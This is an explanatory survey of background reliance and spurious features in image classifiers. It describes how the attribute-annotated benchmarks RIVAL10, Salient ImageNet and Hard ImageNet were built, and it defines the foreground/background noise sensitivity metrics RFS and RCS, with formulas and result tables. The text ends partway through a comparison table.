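# Spurious features and background reliance in image classifiers: what attribute-annotated benchmarks show

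## Spurious features, backgrounds and the models tested

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that names what a photograph shows by choosing from a fixed list of class labels. Classifiers do very well on photographs that resemble their training photographs, but they can fail on ones that differ only in the scenery around the object.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated background reliance with a commercial image-tagging service and three pictures of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

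Grass is a spurious feature for the label "cow" because it is correlated with the label in the training photographs but does not make the animal a cow. Horns and head shape are core features, which are part of the object and relevant to its class. The foreground is the pixels of the labelled object, and the background is all the other pixels. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, write this with a mask $m$, a grid with a 1 at every object pixel and a 0 elsewhere. The foreground of an image $x$ is then $x \odot m$ and its background is $x \odot (1-m)$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A background is not always spurious, since a plain studio wall that appears behind every class is not correlated with any label. Training a model on cows in pastures and then using it on cows on beaches is an example of distribution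 shift, which means that the images a model is used on come from a different mix than its training images.

### Why training rewards the background

Training feeds the network labelled images, computes a loss (a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label) and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The loss does not depend on which pixels the network used to produce its output.

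Waterbirds is an artificial benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. By Roder and Schweighofer's count, 4,555 of its 4,795 training images show a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, so a model could get 95% of the training labels right from the scene alone. It would need to recognize the birds only for the other 5%, and the scene is often easier to learn. When Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard network on these images, it reached 93.6% accuracy overall but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene (worst-group accuracy). Without the 240 exceptions in the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%.

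Trained models are usually tested on unseen images from the same source as the training images. This catches memorisation but not reliance on spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy case in which a network had to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score equally well on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

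Beery and colleagues measured the same effect on real photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal images from the camera sites it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new sites in the same region. A conventional test would have measured only the lower error rate. Cropping each image to a box around the animal, which removed most of the scenery, cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Some of the gap must come from other differences between sites, such as lighting and camera type, or from the scenery left inside the boxes.

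### The benchmark, the networks and their training

Most of the research on this question uses ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted by the noun categories of the dictionary database WordNet. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the 2012 benchmark, a subset with 1,000 classes, more than 100 of them dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that used this subset. It has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers generally use as the test set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that software proposed a label from the text around each image, and paid workers confirmed only that the named object was present. Each image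 got one label, although 15% to 21% of validation images show objects from several classes. A canoe in an image labelled "paddle" therefore counts as background, even though "canoe" is also a class.

Residual networks, or ResNets, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to detect local patterns and apply further filters to the responses in later layers. Adding layers to a plain convolutional network eventually made it worse, even on its own training images. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, fixed this by adding each block's input back to its output, $y = F(x) + x$, so that a block that isn't needed only has to learn $F(x) = 0$. This change cut a 34-layer network's ImageNet error from 28.5% to 25.0%. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is often the model tested. It averages its final filter responses over every position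 in the image, object and background alike, and computes the class scores from those averages.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the network computes the weights from the tokens' contents. A patch of hide can therefore draw on a patch of grass across the picture from the first layer onward, where a convolutional filter needs many layers to reach that far. Many of these models carry one extra token, the CLS token, that stands for no patch. It collects information from the patches for the final decision, as Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) describe in *How Far Is Too Far?*

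Supervised training is the procedure already described: labelled images, a loss, an adjustment of the weights.

Adversarial training inserts a search before each adjustment. An algorithm looks for the change $\delta$ to the pixels that raises the loss most while staying within a budget $\varepsilon$, and the network then trains on the altered image with its original label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

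Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $y$ the label. The usual search for $\delta$ takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings $\delta$ back within the budget after each step. The budget applies to the whole image, object and background alike.

Contrastive pretraining does not require class labels. It trains a network to produce similar outputs for matching inputs and dissimilar outputs for other pairs. SimCLR matches two randomly altered copies of the same photograph, while CLIP matches a photograph with its caption. A model trained on captions can classify images without further training by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picking the closest phrase.

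SimCLR outputs a list of numbers, called features, rather than class scores, so comparing it with a supervised classifier requires adding a linear head. This is a single layer that computes class scores $Wz + b$ from the features $z$. Researchers train $W$ and $b$ on labelled images and keep the rest of the network frozen. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did this for every model they tested on RIVAL10, their ten-class set of ImageNet pictures with object and attribute masks. All the models exceeded 90% accuracy, so differences in overall accuracy explain little of what the study found. But the head can also learn to weight background features if the frozen network supplies them, so a measured dependence on background reflects both the features and the head. The study's comparisons also don't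 isolate the effect of architecture, because the standard vision transformers were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet than the ResNets were, and CLIP on a far larger set of captioned images.

### Is using the background a mistake?

Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious, partly because they mean different things by the word. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Many more objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was unlike what a person would use (53). Some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang doubt the common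 assumption in vision research that backgrounds are irrelevant. One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", in which a person poses with a fish. They argue that the person counts as irrelevant because of the available labels, not because of anything in the picture.

People use context too. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) found that volunteers who briefly saw objects superimposed on scenes named them more accurately when object and scene belonged together. In this experiment the difference arose because mismatched scenes reduced accuracy; matching scenes did not significantly improve it over a scrambled texture. People seem to rely on context less than networks can. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, compared volunteers with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on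 127 broad classes. Given only the object, people scored 81.25% and the network 75.32%. With the object blacked out, people scored 18.36% and the network 41.65%, though the network had trained on about 289,000 such images.

There is also a practical case for using context. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues that not every frequent pairing of object and scene is spurious. Cropping images to the detected object lowered the accuracy of the image-text model SigLIP2 from 82.1% to 77.2% on ImageNet, and that of a specialist biology model from 18.6% to 13.6% on fungi, whose species tend to grow in particular surroundings. Faulty crops probably account for part of both losses. On ObjectNet, a set with deliberately unusual backgrounds, cropping to the object raised a supervised network's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%. A plain crop to the centre of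 the picture gave 37.5%, so much of the gain may come from enlarging the object rather than removing the background. Results for newer chat models that accept images are also mixed. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking out the scene raised one model's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% and lowered another's from 91% to 76%.

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when it carries no information that the core features lack. Suppose the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the model with the smallest weights that fit this example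 predicts $2z_1$ and gives $z_2$ no weight. With $s$, a model can fit the example using smaller weights by predicting $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. This is closer to the true target than $2z_1$ is if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. Including $s$ thus gives $z_2$ a weight that the training data doesn't determine, and whether that weight helps depends on the cases the model is later used on.

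Their experiments showed the same unevenness. In one, a small network predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick, with "wearing earrings" supplied as an extra, spurious input.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
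| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by one point, but it lowered one group's accuracy by eleven points and raised another's by twenty-six. None of these experiments involved backgrounds. The photograph models were trained on only 1,000 labelled examples, and in a companion test on handwritten digits the difference in accuracy shrank as the training set grew. The result therefore shows that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy, but not how large the reduction would be for a network trained on a million photographs.

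*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog breeds against varied backgrounds, treats reliance on a spurious feature as a fault when the feature alone triggers a label for an object that isn't in the picture. That standard is sensible for a classifier whose output people will read as "there is a cow here". But for a fungus guide that will only be used on fungi where they grow, the forest floor is evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake. Whether the reliance is a fault therefore depends on where the model will be used, which can't be determined by measuring the model alone.

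### Three claims about reliance

"The model relies on the background" can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

Background reliance may mean that the model can classify from the background alone. To test this, researchers erase the object and count correct answers. Bersch and colleagues replaced objects with plausible scenery, and six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The result depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues' network, trained only on backgrounds, scored 14.4% on 1,000 classes, which shows how much information backgrounds hold. An ordinary AlexNet had picked up less of that information and scored 3.8% on the same images. Neither score shows what a model does when the object is in view.

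Background reliance may also mean that the output changes when the background changes but the object stays the same. Across 35 models, Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower in the scenes least related to the object than in the most closely related ones. The output can change without being wrong, since confidence can drop while the label stays correct, and a helpful background also changes the output.

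The strongest reading of background reliance is that the background causes the model's errors. Showing this requires a picture that the model gets wrong, but whose object it classifies correctly once the background is removed. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) sorted the pictures in ImageNet-9, a nine-class set with interchangeable backgrounds, using this kind of comparison. Few backgrounds caused an error, but the model classified about 35% of the pictures correctly only with their original backgrounds. The comparison pictures had random new backgrounds rather than empty ones, so some of the errors on those pictures may have come from the new background misleading the model rather than from the loss of the original.

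The cow-on-the-beach example does not meet this standard, because nobody tested the same cow on grass, at the same size and in the same light.

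## How the annotated image sets are made

Class labels show whether a network's answer is correct, but not which part of the image it used. A network can therefore have the same accuracy on two classes while relying on very different features. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi describe a standard network that classified all of their ostrich and triumphal arch images correctly. When they added heavy noise to the regions that people had judged spurious, the network still recognized about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

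A test like this needs a mask for each image. Researchers can pay people to draw the masks, or they can take the masks from a trained network's internal responses and have people judge only what those responses mean.

### RIVAL10: masks drawn by hand

To make RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues merged 20 ImageNet classes in pairs into ten: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. These match the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs that researchers have long used to develop classifiers. The match is loose in places, since the "deer" are gazelles and impalas, which are antelopes. RIVAL10 has 26,484 images, about 21,200 for training and 5,300 for testing.

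Every image in RIVAL10 has a mask of the whole object, a yes-or-no label for each of 18 attributes, and a mask for each attribute that is present. Eleven of the attributes are parts or markings: beak, coloured eyes, ears, floppy ears, horns, long snout, mane, tail, text, wheels and wings. The other seven describe the object as a whole: hairy, long, metallic, patterned, rectangular, tall and wet. Earlier sets also had attribute labels, but one well-known set of bird photographs marked each body part with only a single point.

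Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, label the images. They first have to pass an exam on 20 images whose attributes the researchers already know. According to the supplement to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, 218 people took the exam, 90 passed and 39 went on to do the work. Passing required at least 0.75 on both precision (the share of ticked attributes that are present) and recall (the share of present attributes that the worker ticked). Accuracy would have been a poor test because most attributes are absent from most images. The average image has about four of the 18 attributes, so a worker who ticked nothing would be right about 76% of the time.

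Qualified workers label images in batches of 20 and earn $1.50 per batch. For the zebra, a worker might tick "ears", "mane", "tail" and "patterned". In a second round, workers use a polygon tool or a brush to draw a mask for each ticked attribute, at 10 cents a mask. To qualify for this round, they must pass a drawing test with an average IoU of at least 0.7 over five masks. The mane and the tail get their own masks. "Patterned" is one of seven attributes that describe the whole object, so it reuses the mask of the whole zebra. Workers in this round can also remove attributes that the first worker ticked by mistake.

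About one image in every 20 to 25 was a hidden check, for which the researchers already had correct answers. On these checks, an average of about one in five of the attribute labels workers ticked was wrong before the second round (precision 0.81), and workers missed about one in six of the attributes that were present (recall 0.84). Their masks averaged an IoU of 0.745. The second round could correct only the wrong labels, because nobody drew masks for attributes that the first worker had missed. Some images without a "tail" label therefore probably show a tail.

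Two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.745 share about 85% of their area. Noise aimed at the zebra's mane would therefore miss some of the mane and cover some of the neck or the sky. The same drawing error lowers the IoU more for a small region than for a large one, so masks of whole objects probably have a higher IoU.

The workers recorded 112,707 positive attribute labels, from about two per frog to nearly six per plane. To find out how informative these labels are, Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them alone, and it reached 93.3% accuracy on the test set. The attributes are thus nearly enough to identify the class, but this doesn't show that a network trained on images uses them, which can only be tested by removing an attribute from the image.

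The 93.3% also reflects how different the ten classes are. A network can tell a gazelle from a truck using cues that would be useless for telling a gazelle from an impala. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), two of whom had worked on RIVAL10, describe this as a limit of the dataset in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They add that the linear head fitted for the ten classes may discard core features that the network needed for the original 1,000 classes.

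Most of the networks tested had also trained on most of the test images. RIVAL10 draws on both the training and the validation images of its 20 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. At most 1,000 of the roughly 5,300 test images can therefore come from the validation set, so at least four fifths are ImageNet training images. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but reply that they wanted to understand what information the models use rather than to improve accuracy. This is a reasonable answer if the overlap affects all the models equally, but it may not, since CLIP, for example, had trained on a different collection. If a network can recognize an object with less of it visible in pictures it has trained on, some of the measured differences between models could come from the overlap.

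A more practical limit is the licence in the RIVAL10 code repository, which allows only non-commercial use by universities, non-profits and research institutions.

### Salient ImageNet: masks from a network's neurons

At RIVAL10's rate of 10 cents per mask, hand-drawing one mask for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would cost about $128,000. Someone would also have to guess in advance which attributes matter, and could easily miss a spurious feature that no person would think to use. Singla and Feizi avoided both problems by starting from the features a network had already learned.

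They used a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training. In such networks, single neurons in the last layer before the class scores often respond to something that a person can recognize, such as wires or a patch of ground. This layer has 2,048 neurons, which is too many to inspect for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by their average contribution to the class score:

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

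Here $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the neuron's weight in the score for that class. They kept the five highest-ranked neurons for each class.

Five workers then judged each pairing of a class with a neuron. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it even more, alongside a definition of the class and three example photographs. They decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or part of the background. If most of them chose the main object, the neuron counted as core for that class, and otherwise as spurious. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for "band aid".

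Workers' answers depend on how the researchers word the question. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognizably a dog. The final version asked whether the attribute was part of the object, so limbs counted as core.

Singla and Feizi computed the masks from neuron responses, so no one had to draw them by hand. Before the network averages a neuron's responses over the image, those responses form a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for a ResNet-50 with the usual 224-pixel input. Singla and Feizi rescaled the grid to values between 0 and 1 and stretched it to the size of the image, which gave a soft mask, in which a pixel can belong partly to the feature. They made one for each of the 65 images per class that activated the neuron most.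 To check that the five inspected images represented all 65, they showed workers the top five and bottom five of each set for the spurious neurons. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

This first version covered 232 classes and 52,521 images. Workers judged 160 of its 1,160 pairings spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. Spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons, so inspecting more than five neurons per class would probably have revealed more of them.

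Singla and colleagues then extended the procedure to all 1,000 classes to make Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 5,000 pairings, 4,370 core and 630 spurious. This time workers checked a sample from the top 260 images for each pairing and confirmed that the maps highlighted one consistent thing for 96.48% of the core pairings and 86.83% of the spurious ones. This gave 1,096,160 validated core masks on 565,950 different images. The training part also includes unvalidated masks for images outside the top 260.

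The set has 226,946 test images and 1,054,221 training images. Together these make up the whole ImageNet training set, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already trained on every test image. The overlap is even greater than in RIVAL10.

### What each method costs and misses

Salient ImageNet-1M was much cheaper per mask than RIVAL10. At 10 cents per judgement, having five workers judge each of the 5,000 pairings would cost $2,500, or about a quarter of a cent for each validated core mask, not counting the validation study. RIVAL10's wages, at the rates given, come to at most about $16,000 if one worker did each task, for a fiftieth as many images. The extra money paid for outlines of known quality and a full list of attributes for each image.

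The error figures for the two methods are not comparable. RIVAL10's IoU of 0.745 measures how well a worker's outline fits the correct one. The 96.48% for Salient ImageNet-1M measures whether a neuron's maps point to the same feature from image to image, but a map can do this and still cover the feature badly. Singla and colleagues found that core masks often left out part of the core region and that spurious masks could spill onto the object. For their own tests, they therefore widened the core masks by replacing each pixel's value with the highest value in a 5-by-5 window around it, repeating this 15 times, and treated the rest of the image as non-core. This can move the edge of a mask outward by 30 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, so some background counts as core.

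A more basic problem is that the masks come from the same kind of system they are meant to test. A part of the object gets no core mask if none of the five neurons responds to it, however important it is to other networks. The masks also miss spurious features that other networks use but this one doesn't, and cues that have no location in the image, such as gender and race, the examples Singla and Feizi give. Singla and colleagues used these masks to test 42 models, including adversarially trained ResNets. Noise placed where such a network responds most could plausibly hurt that type of network more than others, which would bias the comparison.

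The method produced no core masks for 15 classes, because workers judged all five neurons for each class to be spurious. These classes are probably among those where classifiers rely most on spurious features, and so among the most important to test. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) returned to hand-drawn masks for these classes, which include dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, snorkel, hockey puck and the space bar of a keyboard.

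Hard ImageNet has 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. Workers had to reach an IoU of 0.65 on an exam and averaged 0.76 on the hidden checks. Five people outlined the object in each validation image, and the final mask kept the pixels that most of them had included, so a single careless outline had little effect on it. The training masks lack this safeguard. Hard ImageNet also keeps ImageNet's split between training and validation images, which avoids the overlap described above. For the same reason, its comparisons with RIVAL10 use only the RIVAL10 images that come from ImageNet's validation set.

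The masks also suggest why these classes are hard. The objects are smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10, and they often appear beside larger things, as a space bar does beside the other keys. Standard testing resizes each image and crops it to a central square. This never removes more than a quarter of a RIVAL10 object, but it removes some Hard ImageNet objects completely, so a classifier can only label those images correctly from the surroundings. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ImageNet, where background cues tend to be stronger when the object is small or off-centre.

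Each training image in Hard ImageNet is also ranked within its class by the strength of its spurious cues. The ranks come from the activations of the same neurons used in Salient ImageNet, so they still depend on that one network.

| Set | Images | Classes | Source of the masks | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | 26,484 | 10, from 20 in ImageNet | People outline the object and its attributes | Average IoU of 0.745 |
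| Salient ImageNet | 52,521 | 232 | Activation maps of neurons | Consistent maps for 95% of spurious pairings |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | Activation maps of neurons | Consistent maps for 96.48% of core and 86.83% of spurious pairings |
| Hard ImageNet | 19,847 | 15 | People outline the object | Average IoU of 0.76 |

### Automatic segmentation in 2025 and 2026

Object masks have since become very quick to make. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and returns a mask for every matching object in an image. The model takes about 30 milliseconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, whereas RIVAL10's workers needed an estimated 30 to 45 seconds per mask. At the model's speed, masking the main object in all of RIVAL10's images would take about 13 minutes, and running one phrase on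 each ImageNet training image would take about 11 hours.

The masks are still worse than careful human ones on difficult material. On a benchmark with a very wide range of phrases, SAM 3 reached 74% of estimated human performance. That score covers both deciding whether the named thing is in the image and outlining it. The first part matters less for ImageNet, because the images are already labeled with the object they contain. On outlines alone, SAM 3 scored 65.9 and people scored 77.0, though the gap is probably smaller for common objects. Human annotation work has also changed. To build SAM 3's training data, Carion and colleagues used language models to check the proposed masks and sent the failures to people for correction, which roughly doubled annotation speed.

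Researchers who study backgrounds already use automatic tools to make masks. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) made foreground and background masks for ImageNet with Grounded SAM, which combines a detector that finds named objects with an earlier version of SAM that outlines them. Roder and Schweighofer make two masks per image by applying different thresholds to a detector's output. One mask is meant to keep background out of the cut-out object, and the other is meant to keep traces of the object out of the background. A single mask with a blurry edge can't fully do both.

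Automatic masking is still circular, but in a different way. *ForAug* (2025) generates several candidate masks for each image with Grounded SAM and scores them using six classifiers trained on the original dataset. A mask scores higher when the classifiers assign the right class to the foreground but not to the background, and very large foregrounds are penalized. If those classifiers rely on water to recognize ships, a mask that includes some of the water could score higher.

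SAM 3 could have a related problem. Carion and colleagues gave it a separate component that predicts whether the named object is present, partly because context from the whole image helps with that prediction. The model may therefore be more likely to miss an object in an unusual place, such as a cow on a beach, and tests of background reliance need such images. People can check for this by inspecting the images for which the model returns no mask, which is far less work than drawing all the masks by hand.

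Someone still has to decide which features count as core. SAM 3 can outline a matchstick, or a matchstick with its flame, depending on the phrase it is given. Singla and colleagues treat the flame as spurious, though they note that it is good evidence of a match when the stick is barely visible.

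## Adding noise to the object or the background

With an object mask, researchers can add noise to only one part of an image. Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10's masks to add random noise to the object in one copy of each test image and to the background in another, then compared how often a network still named the right class. On average, noise on the object reduced accuracy more, but in a surprising number of images noise on the background did more harm.

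### The noise protocol

Moayeri and colleagues first froze each pretrained network and trained a linear head on it to classify images into the ten RIVAL10 classes, making ten passes through the training images. Without noise, accuracy on the test images ranged from 91.8% for a small adversarially trained ResNet to 99.7% for the largest DeiT, a vision transformer trained on heavily altered copies of the standard ImageNet images.

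Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1. For every value, the researchers draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $x$ is the image, $n$ the grid of random numbers and $m$ the object mask, the two noisy copies are

$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot (1-m))$$

Clipping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1, so the result is still a valid image. The seven noise levels are equally spaced, from $\sigma = 30/255$ (about 0.12) to $\sigma = 210/255$ (about 0.82). Each image gets ten fresh draws of noise at each level, which makes about 350,000 trials per network.

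Moayeri and colleagues chose added noise to preserve the content of the image. The lowest noise level, which looks like heavy film grain, largely does so. At the highest level, clipping turns more than half of the colour values in the noisy region into exactly 0 or 1, so little fine detail can survive.

### Relative foreground sensitivity

Let $a_{fg}$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the foreground and $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background. The plain difference $a_{bg} - a_{fg}$ is a poor basis for comparing networks, because some tolerate noise much better than others. A network that shrugs off noise everywhere will show a small gap even if it ignores the background completely, and so will a network that fails under any noise at all. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy $\bar{a} = (a_{fg} + a_{bg})/2$,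 and call the result relative foreground sensitivity:

$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The denominator comes from plotting each network as a point in the unit square, with $a_{fg}$ on the horizontal axis and $a_{bg}$ on the vertical axis. A network on the diagonal $a_{fg} = a_{bg}$ is equally sensitive to both kinds of noise. Networks with the same average accuracy $\bar{a}$ lie on a line perpendicular to this diagonal, which it crosses at $(\bar{a}, \bar{a})$. A network's signed distance from that crossing is $(a_{bg} - a_{fg})/\sqrt{2}$.

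Moving the point up and to the left along the line brings it to the edge of the square. If $\bar{a}$ is at most 0.5, the point reaches the left edge at $(0, 2\bar{a})$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,\bar{a}$ from the diagonal. If $\bar{a}$ is larger, it reaches the top edge at $(2\bar{a}-1, 1)$, which is $\sqrt{2}(1-\bar{a})$ away. Dividing the network's distance from the diagonal by this maximum gives the formula. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

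The same 20-point gap can give different values:

| Accuracy, noise on object | Accuracy, noise on background | Average | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

When the average accuracy is above 0.5, the denominator of RFS equals the sum of the two error rates, so RFS compares error rates. In the first row, the network makes twice as many errors with noise on the object (40%) as with noise on the background (20%), and a two-to-one ratio always gives an RFS of 0.33. When the average accuracy is below 0.5, the denominator equals the sum of the two accuracies, so RFS compares accuracies. In the second row, the network classifies twice as many images correctly with noise on the background as with noise on the object.

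RFS becomes unstable when accuracy is near 0 or 1, because its denominator is then close to zero. Accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99 also give an RFS of 0.33, although they differ by only about 53 of RIVAL10's 5,308 test images. A network that scores 100% with noise on the background and 99.9% with noise on the object has an RFS of 1, the highest possible value. This instability matters most at low noise levels, where the stronger networks can stay close to their clean accuracy.

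A network's RFS also depends on the errors it makes without noise. Suppose that noise on the object lowers the accuracy of two networks by 20 points each, and noise on the background lowers it by 10. If the first network has 100% accuracy without noise, its error rates under noise are 20% and 10%, and its RFS is 0.33. If the second has 92%, its error rates are 28% and 18%, and its RFS is 0.22. Moayeri and colleagues argue that clean accuracy above 90% essentially controls for classification ability, but a range from 91.8% to 99.7% is wide enough for this effect to occur.

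The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR had the lowest RFS, and in the main comparison they also had the lowest clean accuracy. Low clean accuracy probably does not fully explain their low RFS, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a smaller attack budget reached 97.3% on clean images, and Moayeri and colleagues found that the budget made little difference to RFS.

### Single images and object classes

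To score a single image, Moayeri and colleagues replace accuracy with the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With $p_{fg}$ and $p_{bg}$ for the two noisy copies and $\bar{p}$ for their average, the per-image RFS is

$$iRFS = \frac{p_{bg} - p_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{p},\, 1-\bar{p})}$$

If a network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9 when the ship is noisy and 0.6 when the sea is noisy, the image scores −0.6. The score's instability near 0 and 1 is worse for single images, because networks often assign them probabilities close to 1. Probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but they give a score of size 0.82, larger than in the ship example. The sign of a per-image score is therefore more informative than its size.

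Moayeri and colleagues plotted these scores for four classes and five networks of similar size. Ships and birds often had negative scores, meaning that noise on the background did more damage than noise on the object. One sentence in the paper has "cats" in place of "birds", probably by mistake, since the plot's caption and a later passage about the plot both have "birds". The pattern was weaker in the transformers. Standard ones were more sensitive to the object in every class, while DeiTs had mixed results.

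The finding makes sense given the ten classes. RIVAL10's ships are ocean liners and container vessels, which are nearly always photographed on water, while its cars, cats and trucks normally are not. Moayeri and colleagues say they can't predict from their study what would happen on a harder task, where networks might have to use the object more or might exploit any available cue.

Differences in object size make classes harder to compare. With the same noise strength per pixel, a larger region receives more total noise. Birds and ships seem to have relatively small masks, since Moayeri and colleagues use mask size to explain another of their results for these two classes. Background noise would then cover more of the picture for a bird than for a class whose objects fill the frame.

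If an object fills a quarter of the picture, noise of equal strength per pixel gives the background about 1.7 times as much total noise as the object, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared noise values (the L2 norm). To check whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the test with equal total noise in both regions, at eight levels from 25 to 200. For an object of that size, the noise per pixel is then about 1.7 times as strong on the object as on the background. The trends across networks were nearly identical, and the differences between classes were slightly smaller.

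This is good evidence that region size doesn't explain the differences between networks, which all received the same images and masks anyway. The class effects are less certain, because equal total noise may not destroy equal amounts of useful information. Networks might also learn to rely more on the background when an object is small, in which case part of the size effect would be real reliance on the background.

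### Relative core sensitivity

Singla and colleagues applied the same formula to Salient ImageNet-1M, with core and non-core regions in place of foreground and background. They named each accuracy after the region left clean, so "core accuracy" is accuracy when the noise is outside the core region, and "spurious accuracy" is accuracy when the noise is on the core region. Relative core sensitivity is core accuracy minus spurious accuracy, divided by the largest possible difference.

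The test is much larger than the one on RIVAL10, covering 985 classes, about 227,000 images and 42 networks. It averages accuracy by class so that each class counts equally. Networks trained to classify ImageNet keep their original final layer, which avoids the distortion that a new ten-class head could introduce. Only self-supervised networks such as SimCLR need a new linear head.

The larger test is cruder in other ways. It uses a single noise level, $\sigma = 0.25$, and soft masks that the researchers widened, so the noise fades gradually at the edge of a region. Using a single level is a limitation because the ranking of networks can depend on the level. In the RIVAL10 test, the RFS of transformers rose with the noise level, while that of ResNets stayed roughly constant.

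Four of the 42 networks show how much the denominator matters:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Noise outside core | Noise on core | Gap in points | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 26.9 | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 3.0 | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 9.6 | 0.12 |
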